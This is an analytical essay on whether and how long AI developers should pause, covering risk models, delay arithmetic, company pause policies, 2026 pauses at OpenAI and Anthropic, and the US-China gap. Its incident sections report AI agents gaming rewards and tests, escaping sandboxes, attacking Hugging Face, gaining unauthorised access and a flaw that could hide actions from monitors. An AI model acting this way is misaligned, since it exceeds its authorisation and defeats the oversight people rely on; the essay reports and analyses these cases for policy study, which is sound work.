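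One lab's restraint reduces risk more if every lab adds its own danger. In Gan's model, each of three labs contributes a third of the hazard, so if one practically stopped and the other two changed nothing, the risk would fall from 75% to about 61%. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends only on the most capable firm, so if two firms are level and one pauses alone, the danger does not fall. Gan's assumption better fits accidents with each company's own agents, while the other better fits a danger that arises when anyone reaches a certain capability.

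In all these models, the rivals also share the same view of the risk. If one firm in the earlier example believed that λ was 0.05 and the other that it was 0.2, the optimistic firm would race, as in the one-off games. The worried firm could not reduce the danger by pausing, because its rival would still be above the safety threshold. The optimistic firm would have no reason to join it in pacing unless it came to believe that λ was at least 0.1.

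## How much safety a delay buys

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* pause because safety research catches up while they wait, but the model simply assumes that it does. Suppose every developer in the world waited, so that nobody lost ground to a rival. The delay would still be worthwhile only if three premises were true:

1. Making advanced AI safe takes more time than developers would otherwise have.
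2. People would use the extra time to make it safer.
3. The risk from AI would fall faster than other harms built up.

The third premise matters because waiting also harms people. People would die during the delay from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen before it was built.

### The break-even rule

Delay is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in AI risk outweighs what people lose by waiting another year. If another year of safety work lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 18%, whether that two-percentage-point reduction justifies the delay depends on the other risks people face during the year.

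Carlsmith gives two figures for those risks. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so the average person has a 0.75% chance of dying during a one-year delay. For humanity as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future) from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut AI risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve for each of the first few years of delay, though maybe not for decades.

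The exact threshold is slightly lower, because waiting does no harm in cases where an earlier launch would have killed everyone. If *P* is the AI risk and *m* the yearly background risk, waiting is worthwhile as long as *P* falls by more than *m*(1 − *P*) a year. At *P* = 20% and *m* = 0.75%, that is 0.6 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, balanced the same two dangers and was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept an even higher AI risk.

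The rule also counts against some arguments for a pause. If AI risk is only 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which barely offsets the assumed risk from other catastrophes. Carlsmith supports restraint, but he criticises advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling, or who would not resume without something like a formal proof of safety.

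### Bostrom's case for short delays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs the same costs and usually arrives at shorter delays. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom assumes that people have about 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy even with a 97% chance of killing everyone, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

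He does not recommend that gamble, because people can also wait for a safer launch. In his simplest timing model, AI risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of eight months. The best delay is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%. The best delay is also shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

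The surgery comparison has a weakness, since a patient chooses an operation for herself, while whoever launches superintelligence chooses for everyone, and people's interests differ. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick would generally gain from an earlier launch, and the young and healthy from a later one.

### Why their answers differ

The following table shows the delays from Bostrom's simple model under different assumptions, with AI risk starting at 20%. The first column of delays is his. The other three are calculations from his equations, and the last two columns use Carlsmith's figures.

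| Yearly fall in AI risk, as a share of what remains | Bostrom's assumptions | Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | Death rate of 0.75% | Only humanity's survival counts, with 0.1% other risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 11 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.1 years | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |

The death rate makes a surprisingly large difference to the length of the delay. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, which is 1 divided by the 40 years that people have left. For 8 billion people, that means 200 million deaths next year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. Carlsmith suspects that 2.5% is much too high, though he says he has not fully worked out why the figures differ. He is right for a delay of a few years, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades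 from now. The 11-year figure is somewhat too long, because today's population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise. Even so, correcting the death rate lengthens the delay from months to roughly a decade, without giving any weight to future generations.

The result also depends on superintelligence ending ageing. If it only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the best delay would again be about 11 years, even at Bostrom's death rate. Carlsmith doubts that the model captures what people want, because it implies that they should be obsessed with staying alive until superintelligence arrives, and few people are.

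The case for delay depends most on whether future generations are counted. They lose everything if humanity dies out, but very little if superintelligence arrives ten years later. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore them. Bostrom leaves them to later work, but cites his own 2003 finding that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk, so the two disagree less about morality than their conclusions suggest.

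However, neither of them establishes how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by only 1% of its level each year, waiting does not help people alive today, whichever of these assumptions is used. Someone who wants a delay for their sake needs evidence that safety work would reduce the risk faster than that.

### What automated safety researchers have achieved

Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one alignment problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which the newer Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (tricks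 that get a model to help with harmful requests).

For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and received a score on three to five tests of the fault. It then shared the result with the others and tried again. The agents could not see the test questions or train the small model on a stronger model's answers. A separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

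The top-scoring methods reduced all ten faults on a further test that the agents had not known about. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for fixing seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues concede that the comparison was unfair, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for each researcher.

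The experiment most relevant to a delay used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A company could run 16 such efforts one after another in a six-week delay, and many more in parallel.

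This is good evidence that people could use extra time to correct faults they already know how to measure, but it does not show how much the chance of a catastrophe would fall. The agents need a test to improve against, and nobody has tests for faults that are still unknown or too rare to notice. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also expect some serious faults to appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability.

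Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by luck. None of the methods the paper reports came from these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and covers only "well-characterized" faults, which fits the evidence better. Anthropic's summary of the study, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, describes the results as "early positive signals".

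Automated research could also make people wrongly confident. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. AIs doing this research could therefore produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a year of such work seems to cut the risk from 20% to 5% but really cuts it to 15%. The year has helped, but developers who would have kept waiting if they had known the risk was 15% now go ahead.

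The delay needed also depends on whether people or AIs do the alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, would use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the enhancements and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. He thinks building AIs that can safely do the research is a better bet, but a pause would have to leave those AIs enough compute.

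### Whether safety research needs stronger models

A pause could deprive safety researchers of the models they need to study, as Amodei argues about the one proposed in 2023. Stopping then would also have left them with GPT-4, a far weaker assistant than the Claude model in the August study.

However, researchers could keep working on existing models during a pause on new training, and they have much left to do with them. The agents in the August study developed their main methods on models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In separate week-long runs, they also reduced all ten faults at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The experiment with Sonnet 5 suggests that researchers do not always need a stronger model to improve the next one.

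The objection therefore becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts, because researchers run out of useful things to learn from the same models. It is a good argument against stopping for decades with no way to resume, but a weak one against waiting six months. Carlsmith's preferred standards would largely avoid the problem because they let developers move to the next level once they meet the requirements.

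### The overhang objection

Chips and ideas may pile up during a pause, causing AI to jump ahead when the pause ends. People call this unused potential an overhang. Bostrom warns that the jump could be riskier than steady progress, and that society would have missed the chance to adapt to the weaker systems in between. In an extreme case, a pause could last until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware and governments could no longer control them.

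A two-year ban on large training runs could create a large overhang. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued during the ban, the same chips would be eight times as effective for training at the end. If the world's stock of AI chips also doubled each year, the largest possible training run would use 32 times as much effective compute. In a six-week delay, better algorithms would add only about 13%.

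The size of the overhang depends on what a pause covers. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pauses and company safety policies, warns about a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves companies free to improve algorithms, refine existing models and buy more chips. A pause that also limited chip production and research on new methods would leave a smaller overhang but would be harder to enforce. Even without those limits, algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because companies would have less compute for experiments and less reason to invest.

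Governments could also lift the limits in steps, with a safety check at each one, so that nobody could use the whole overhang at once. Even if AI jumped to where it would have been without the pause, people would know more about how to control the same models because of the safety research done in the meantime. The world would be worse off only if the jump did more harm than the research did good, for example by setting off a fiercer race or leaving no time to test the models in between. That is quite possible after a badly designed pause of several years, but unlikely after a few weeks.

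### Pausing early or late

Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system and use its abilities to help with safety. He expects a "safety windfall" at this point, then slower progress as researchers run out of easy improvements.

In Bostrom's scenarios, AI risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists and 25% a year for the following year. If the risk started at 20%, a 1.3-year pause during this period would reduce it to about 10.5%. In one of the scenarios, risk falls by 5% a year before the system exists, so a pause of the same length then would reduce it to 18.7%. The later pause therefore reduces risk by about seven times as much. But Bostrom assumed these rates, and nobody has measured such a rapid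 fall in risk once a system exists.

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away and the risk is 20% now. If developers could build it today, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends that they do so and then pause for 1.3 years. Taking the five years first would lower the final risk from 10.5% to about 8%. If the only goal is to reach a safe launch, the slower route is better when the background risk is below about 0.5% a year. So Bostrom's advice to hurry suits people now alive, even at Carlsmith's lower death rate, but it is bad for humanity's long-term survival. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

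A late pause may be harder to carry out, because developers will be most tempted to continue when they seem close to winning. The world could also become more dangerous during the pause if models just short of superintelligence helped people make biological weapons. Carlsmith sees this danger as a reason to pause earlier, while Bostrom sees it as a reason to keep a late pause short. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, doubling the death rate cuts the best pause from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

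If nothing bad happens during an early pause and researchers learn little from it, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when pausing would help more. But a short early pause could give companies and governments practice in stopping, checking and restarting, which they would need for a late one.

Bostrom also models developers who test a system repeatedly instead of choosing a launch date in advance. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This does better than a fixed delay in all eight of his scenarios, although the gains are small and his tests can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. It works only if developers postpone the launch when a system fails a test. They would also have to contain the system while they studied it, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during that kind of internal test.

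## What a company loses by pausing alone

A company that pauses alone can do the same safety work as one that pauses together with its rivals, but its rivals keep developing AI in the meantime. If it resumes before they catch up, it loses part of its lead, but if it stays paused while they overtake it, it may lose its business.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops all development, while everyone else carries on at the same speed.

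| Length of the wait | Position against the nearest rival | What the company can sell |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks ahead | The best model |
| 3 months | Level | One of the two best models |
| 6 months | 3 months behind | The second-best model, at most |
| 7 months | 4 months behind | A model about as good as the free ones |

The last row relies on Epoch AI's estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

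A six-week pause does more damage to the company in second place than to the leader. The second-place company starts three months behind and ends four and a half months behind, when its customers could get slightly better results from a free model. The lead also changes hands so often that companies may be unsure which of them is ahead, and a company can lose its lead before deciding whether to use it to pause.

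Real pauses usually set a company back less than this because they rarely stop all its work. If smaller research projects continue and produce half of the usual progress, a six-week pause shortens the company's lead by only three weeks. The company's computing power also keeps growing. If its chips double each year and algorithms improve at the rate Carlsmith cites, a training run that starts six weeks late can use about 22% more effective compute. The delayed model should therefore be better than one trained on time, though customers get it later.

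The loss of revenue can be large while it lasts. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. If a pause delayed growth at that rate by six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower than without the pause. The company could recover most of this loss if it caught up, because customers who had left for a better model would be free to come back.

Other losses last longer. An engineer who leaves for a rival takes her experience with her. A company that sells shares while the price is low gives up more ownership to raise the same money, and it can't reverse the sale when the price recovers. If AI systems made development four times as fast, falling six weeks behind would matter more, because the company would be missing progress that now takes 24 weeks. Companies that believe in recursive self-improvement fear that a rival could use those weeks to reach a position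 nobody could challenge, which would make the loss permanent.

A pause can also benefit a company. The company can repair security flaws before a thief or one of its own agents exploits them, and it may keep worried employees. OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems had both recently left when the company announced a pause in August 2026. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of its researchers would have left if it had not paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

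### What dropping out would cost

A company that stopped training frontier models for good would lose most of its income within a year or so, because customers pay mainly for the newest ones. It would still have contracts for years of chips and data centres, so it could not simply become a small safety institute. It would have to sell those contracts, most likely to the rivals whose speed it was worried about.

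A company that pauses alone would probably also lose influence over the rules, since governments consult the companies that build the strongest systems. But giving up a business worth over a trillion dollars would make its warning much more believable. Pausing would also keep the company's own agents from attacking anyone and leave less for spies to steal. In Gan's model, a lab that nearly stops its capability research achieves about a quarter of what a rule for all labs would.

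The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have named conditions under which they would stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and OpenAI calls this a commitment that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong, or why he would then stop. Outsiders cannot hold either company to such a vague condition, because the company's own leaders decide whether it has been met.

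### Anthropic's promise to pause

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as the research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This could have forced Anthropic to fall behind, because the promise applied even when rivals were close.

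Several leading developers published their own versions of the policy, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, and GovAI says that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a company gives up very little by adopting a framework until the framework requires a delay, so the policy's spread does not show that rivals would copy a pause.

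The promises also proved easy to change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including tests for early warning signs, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections without those detailed tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. By then Anthropic had set some capability thresholds for the fourth level. It had also disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up document linked from its list of versions.

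On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. According to Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, the company said that pausing alone could leave the world "less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also said the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so at most it was still promising to pause when it had one.

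The argument is weaker if each company's agents can cause a separate disaster, as the incidents of that summer suggested. In that case, a careful company that pauses removes its own share of the danger, even if no other company does the same.

It also fails as a general rule for a close race. Suppose three companies are one month apart, and each has promised to pause only if it is at least two months ahead. All three could know their safeguards are inadequate, and none would have to pause. The exception applies in the kind of race that makes companies careless. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's later statement that Anthropic would stop if it thought safety impossible, since stopping alone would let the least careful developers set the pace, just as pausing alone would.

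The timing also drew suspicion because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that put a $200 million contract at risk, although a source said the change was unrelated to the dispute, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old promise mainly with disclosure, through a roadmap for safety work, published risk reports and rules for outside reviewers. The company revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

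The publication Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), but Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training that summer, within six months of the article. No public promise forced either company to pause, though, since each could have rewritten any such promise first.

### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

OpenAI had adopted a similar exception ten months before Anthropic did. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment. It also promised to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective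 level.

This exception is reasonable for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents few attacks by refusing to sell a similar model. The exception makes much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's badly monitored agents do not make OpenAI's agents safer to run without monitoring. A second company that relaxes its rules adds another possible source of disaster.

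The promise to stay more protective would at least prevent companies from repeatedly undercutting one another. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met these conditions. In August 2026 it instead tightened its requirements after an incident of its own. It also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios.

### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let projects resume one by one as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI describes these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)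 and gives a second reason for the pause, which was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

Smaller training runs continued, and safety projects moved into the more secure systems first. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August once the new safety and security requirements were in place, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so customers waited weeks at most.

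OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give a figure. Brockman later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it watches. The monitoring may be the larger burden, because the two weeks are over and the monitoring continues for as long as the company trains strong models. A rival that skips it can use the same chips for research.

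In return, OpenAI got a model that behaved better in its own tests. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI had based the test on the Hugging Face incident, the failure it had been working to prevent, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of failure. Nineteen days after OpenAI published these figures, one of its research models found a different way onto the internet.

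That model exploited a configuration error to get limited access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but Press Trust of India gave the date as 20 September, which fits the length of the pause.

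OpenAI used the pause to let teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much popular web software. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions, so the pause also made other companies' systems safer, including those of OpenAI's competitors.

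Outsiders had few ways to check any of this. OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two weeks in the summer had begun, according to Shepparton News. It announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and the research group Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

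OpenAI also held back a finished product. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI withheld only the release and continued development, and by early December its GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model.

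### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic interrupted its own work several times before it delayed a whole training run. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had started to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to the environments where its models practise tasks and spent about a month testing and repairing them. It flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). During a security drive that also began in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped most work on new product features.

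Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, to learn what such faults can do. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its isolated environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly. This is decent evidence that a month of repairs can prevent serious misbehaviour, though Anthropic ran the experiment and has an interest in the result. The company also admits that the repairs were incomplete and that the remaining faults may have contributed to the incidents it reported that summer.

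After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, announced on 30 November, was larger, and no incident had prompted it. The company planned to start in January but said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it had new products to sell during the wait.

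Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it has built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. It might have needed to do much of this anyway, since a company worried about theft has a selfish reason to secure its systems before it trains a more valuable model. thezvi notes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice, which outsiders cannot easily see.

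The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because smaller projects continue. But the employees it moved to safety and security include some senior technical leaders, whose absence may slow research the most.

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, and how far this sets the company back depends on how useful the model is. If the model would make research 20% faster, the wait loses about 2.3 days of progress. If it would make research ten times as fast, the wait loses 12.6 days. The delay is therefore small now but would grow just as AI systems took over the work, when people would most need time to examine them. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a wait a company would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

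Outsiders can check Anthropic slightly better than they could a few months earlier. According to thezvi, outside evaluators have begun work there, though with less access than Anthropic promised. Anthropic alone decides in January whether its safeguards are good enough to start training.

### Whether rivals followed

None of the companies said it was pausing because a rival had. Anthropic's own incidents prompted its pause. In mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that the safeguards in its 186-page report made a pause unnecessary for its most capable models. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic became the second leading laboratory to disclose a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. If that pause had lasted several weeks by the end of August, Anthropic was probably already holding back some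 training when it said that it did not need to.

OpenAI did influence Anthropic in another way when it disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases of unauthorised access. A company that publishes an accident suffers some embarrassment but keeps its lead. Its rivals have a selfish reason to check whether they have the same problem, so news of danger may spread between competitors more easily than restraint does.

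Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, one day before OpenAI resumed training. Google restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google and Business Today. The launch shows that a competitor can launch a flagship model during an 11-day pause, but not that Google sped up to take advantage, since it must have trained the model well before the pause began. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had drawn a similar contrast between OpenAI and Meta.

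When Anthropic delayed its training run in November, OpenAI's leaders proposed measures for the whole industry but did not delay a run of their own. OpenAI did give something up by publishing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had changed over time, since competitors could learn from the figures. Altman had already told employees that slowing down would make sense only if other laboratories did it too, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI valuta di frenare l’AI, ma solo con gli altri laboratori*. OpenAI's two pauses are compatible with that view, because the company presented both as repairs after an accident, not as attempts to slow the race.

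The cases suggest that a leading company can stop some of its training for a few weeks and stay at the frontier. How much it loses by doing so is unclear, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have sold in the autumn without its pauses. The companies also chose when to stop, and they are more likely to pause when their systems need repair anyway or when they have just released something new. They therefore probably lost less from these pauses than they would from a typical one.

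There is little evidence even on whether rivals copy a pause. Suppose that none of the four main pauses, two at each company, led a rival to stop. Four failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time if each pause had a one in two chance of being copied, and about 32% of the time if the chance were one in four. The record is therefore evidence against rivals usually copying a pause, but they might still do so sometimes. The four cases are also not independent, since they involve the same two companies within five months.

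A long pause could affect both the company and its rivals quite differently from a short one. If Anthropic is still waiting when a competitor has a clearly better model, it will be the first leading developer to fall behind on purpose. Amodei has promised to extend the delay beyond January if the safety work is not good enough, which could put the company in that position.

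## Whether China would catch up if the United States slowed

An American law could stop domestic rivals from overtaking a company that slows down, but it would not bind Chinese companies. This is the basis of the usual objection to an American slowdown. David Sacks, the former Trump official who dared the laboratories to slow down by themselves, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counts. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him while arguing the opposite. The objection needs four premises:

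1. China is close behind the United States.
2. China would keep up its present speed if the United States slowed.
3. China would then pass the United States.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk that the slowdown avoids.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

By most estimates, the best Chinese models of 2026 were about six or seven months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many tests into one score. It takes the best Chinese model on a given day and counts the time since an American model first scored higher. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14.

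The four-month gap cited earlier for open-weight (freely downloadable) models also comes from Epoch AI but covers only the first five months of 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap for open-weight models is usually similar to the gap for Chinese models.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking ability alone. It put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, level with closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But a model that does well on average can still be weak on the hardest tasks. The newer Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when the institute and its American counterpart tested it on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, according to The Decoder.

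Some measures make China look closer. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found China had nearly closed the gap in Arena scores. These scores are based on which of two answers people prefer, and people may like two chatbots equally even if only one can complete a week-long programming task.

The gap also changes sharply whenever a developer releases a model. In July, after Kimi K3 came out, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which cites estimates that the gap could reach nine months. Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, which accounts for part of the difference.

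None of these figures includes models that companies have finished but not released. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds about two months for this, since Chinese companies tend to release their models sooner after finishing them than American companies do. So Chinese companies may be about seven months behind in released models and about nine months behind in finished ones.

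A seven-month gap means that China is now where the United States was seven months ago, but China could take more or less time than that to reach today's American level. The blogger scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. If Chinese companies advanced at three-quarters of the American speed, they would need more than nine months to cover seven months of American progress. The first premise therefore holds for a long pause, but a six-week pause would use up only about a fifth of the visible lead.

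### What a follower gains from the leader

Chinese developers can copy some abilities from stronger models instead of discovering how to produce them. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. According to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after the company trained it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model. Companies at the frontier have no stronger model to imitate, so they have to teach their models these skills by trial and error, which now takes more than half of American firms' computing resources.

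Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but OpenAI has made similar ones.

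Copying a method is also cheaper than finding it, because the follower already knows it works. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Followers can also hire the leader's staff, read its published research, steal its secrets or buy last year's training data at a discount. ChinaTalk compares all this to "drafting" in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader.

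A developer that depends on copying its rivals' models will struggle to overtake them. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude might keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to surpass. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original.

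### How much China depends on American progress

ChinaTalk's argument, published in December 2026, starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put China about 13 months behind. The Institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves roughly the gap that researchers observe. ChinaTalk thinks the other benefits of drafting help China a little more, so it would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation and those other benefits.

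China would probably slow down too if the United States did, because it would have fewer new models and methods to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

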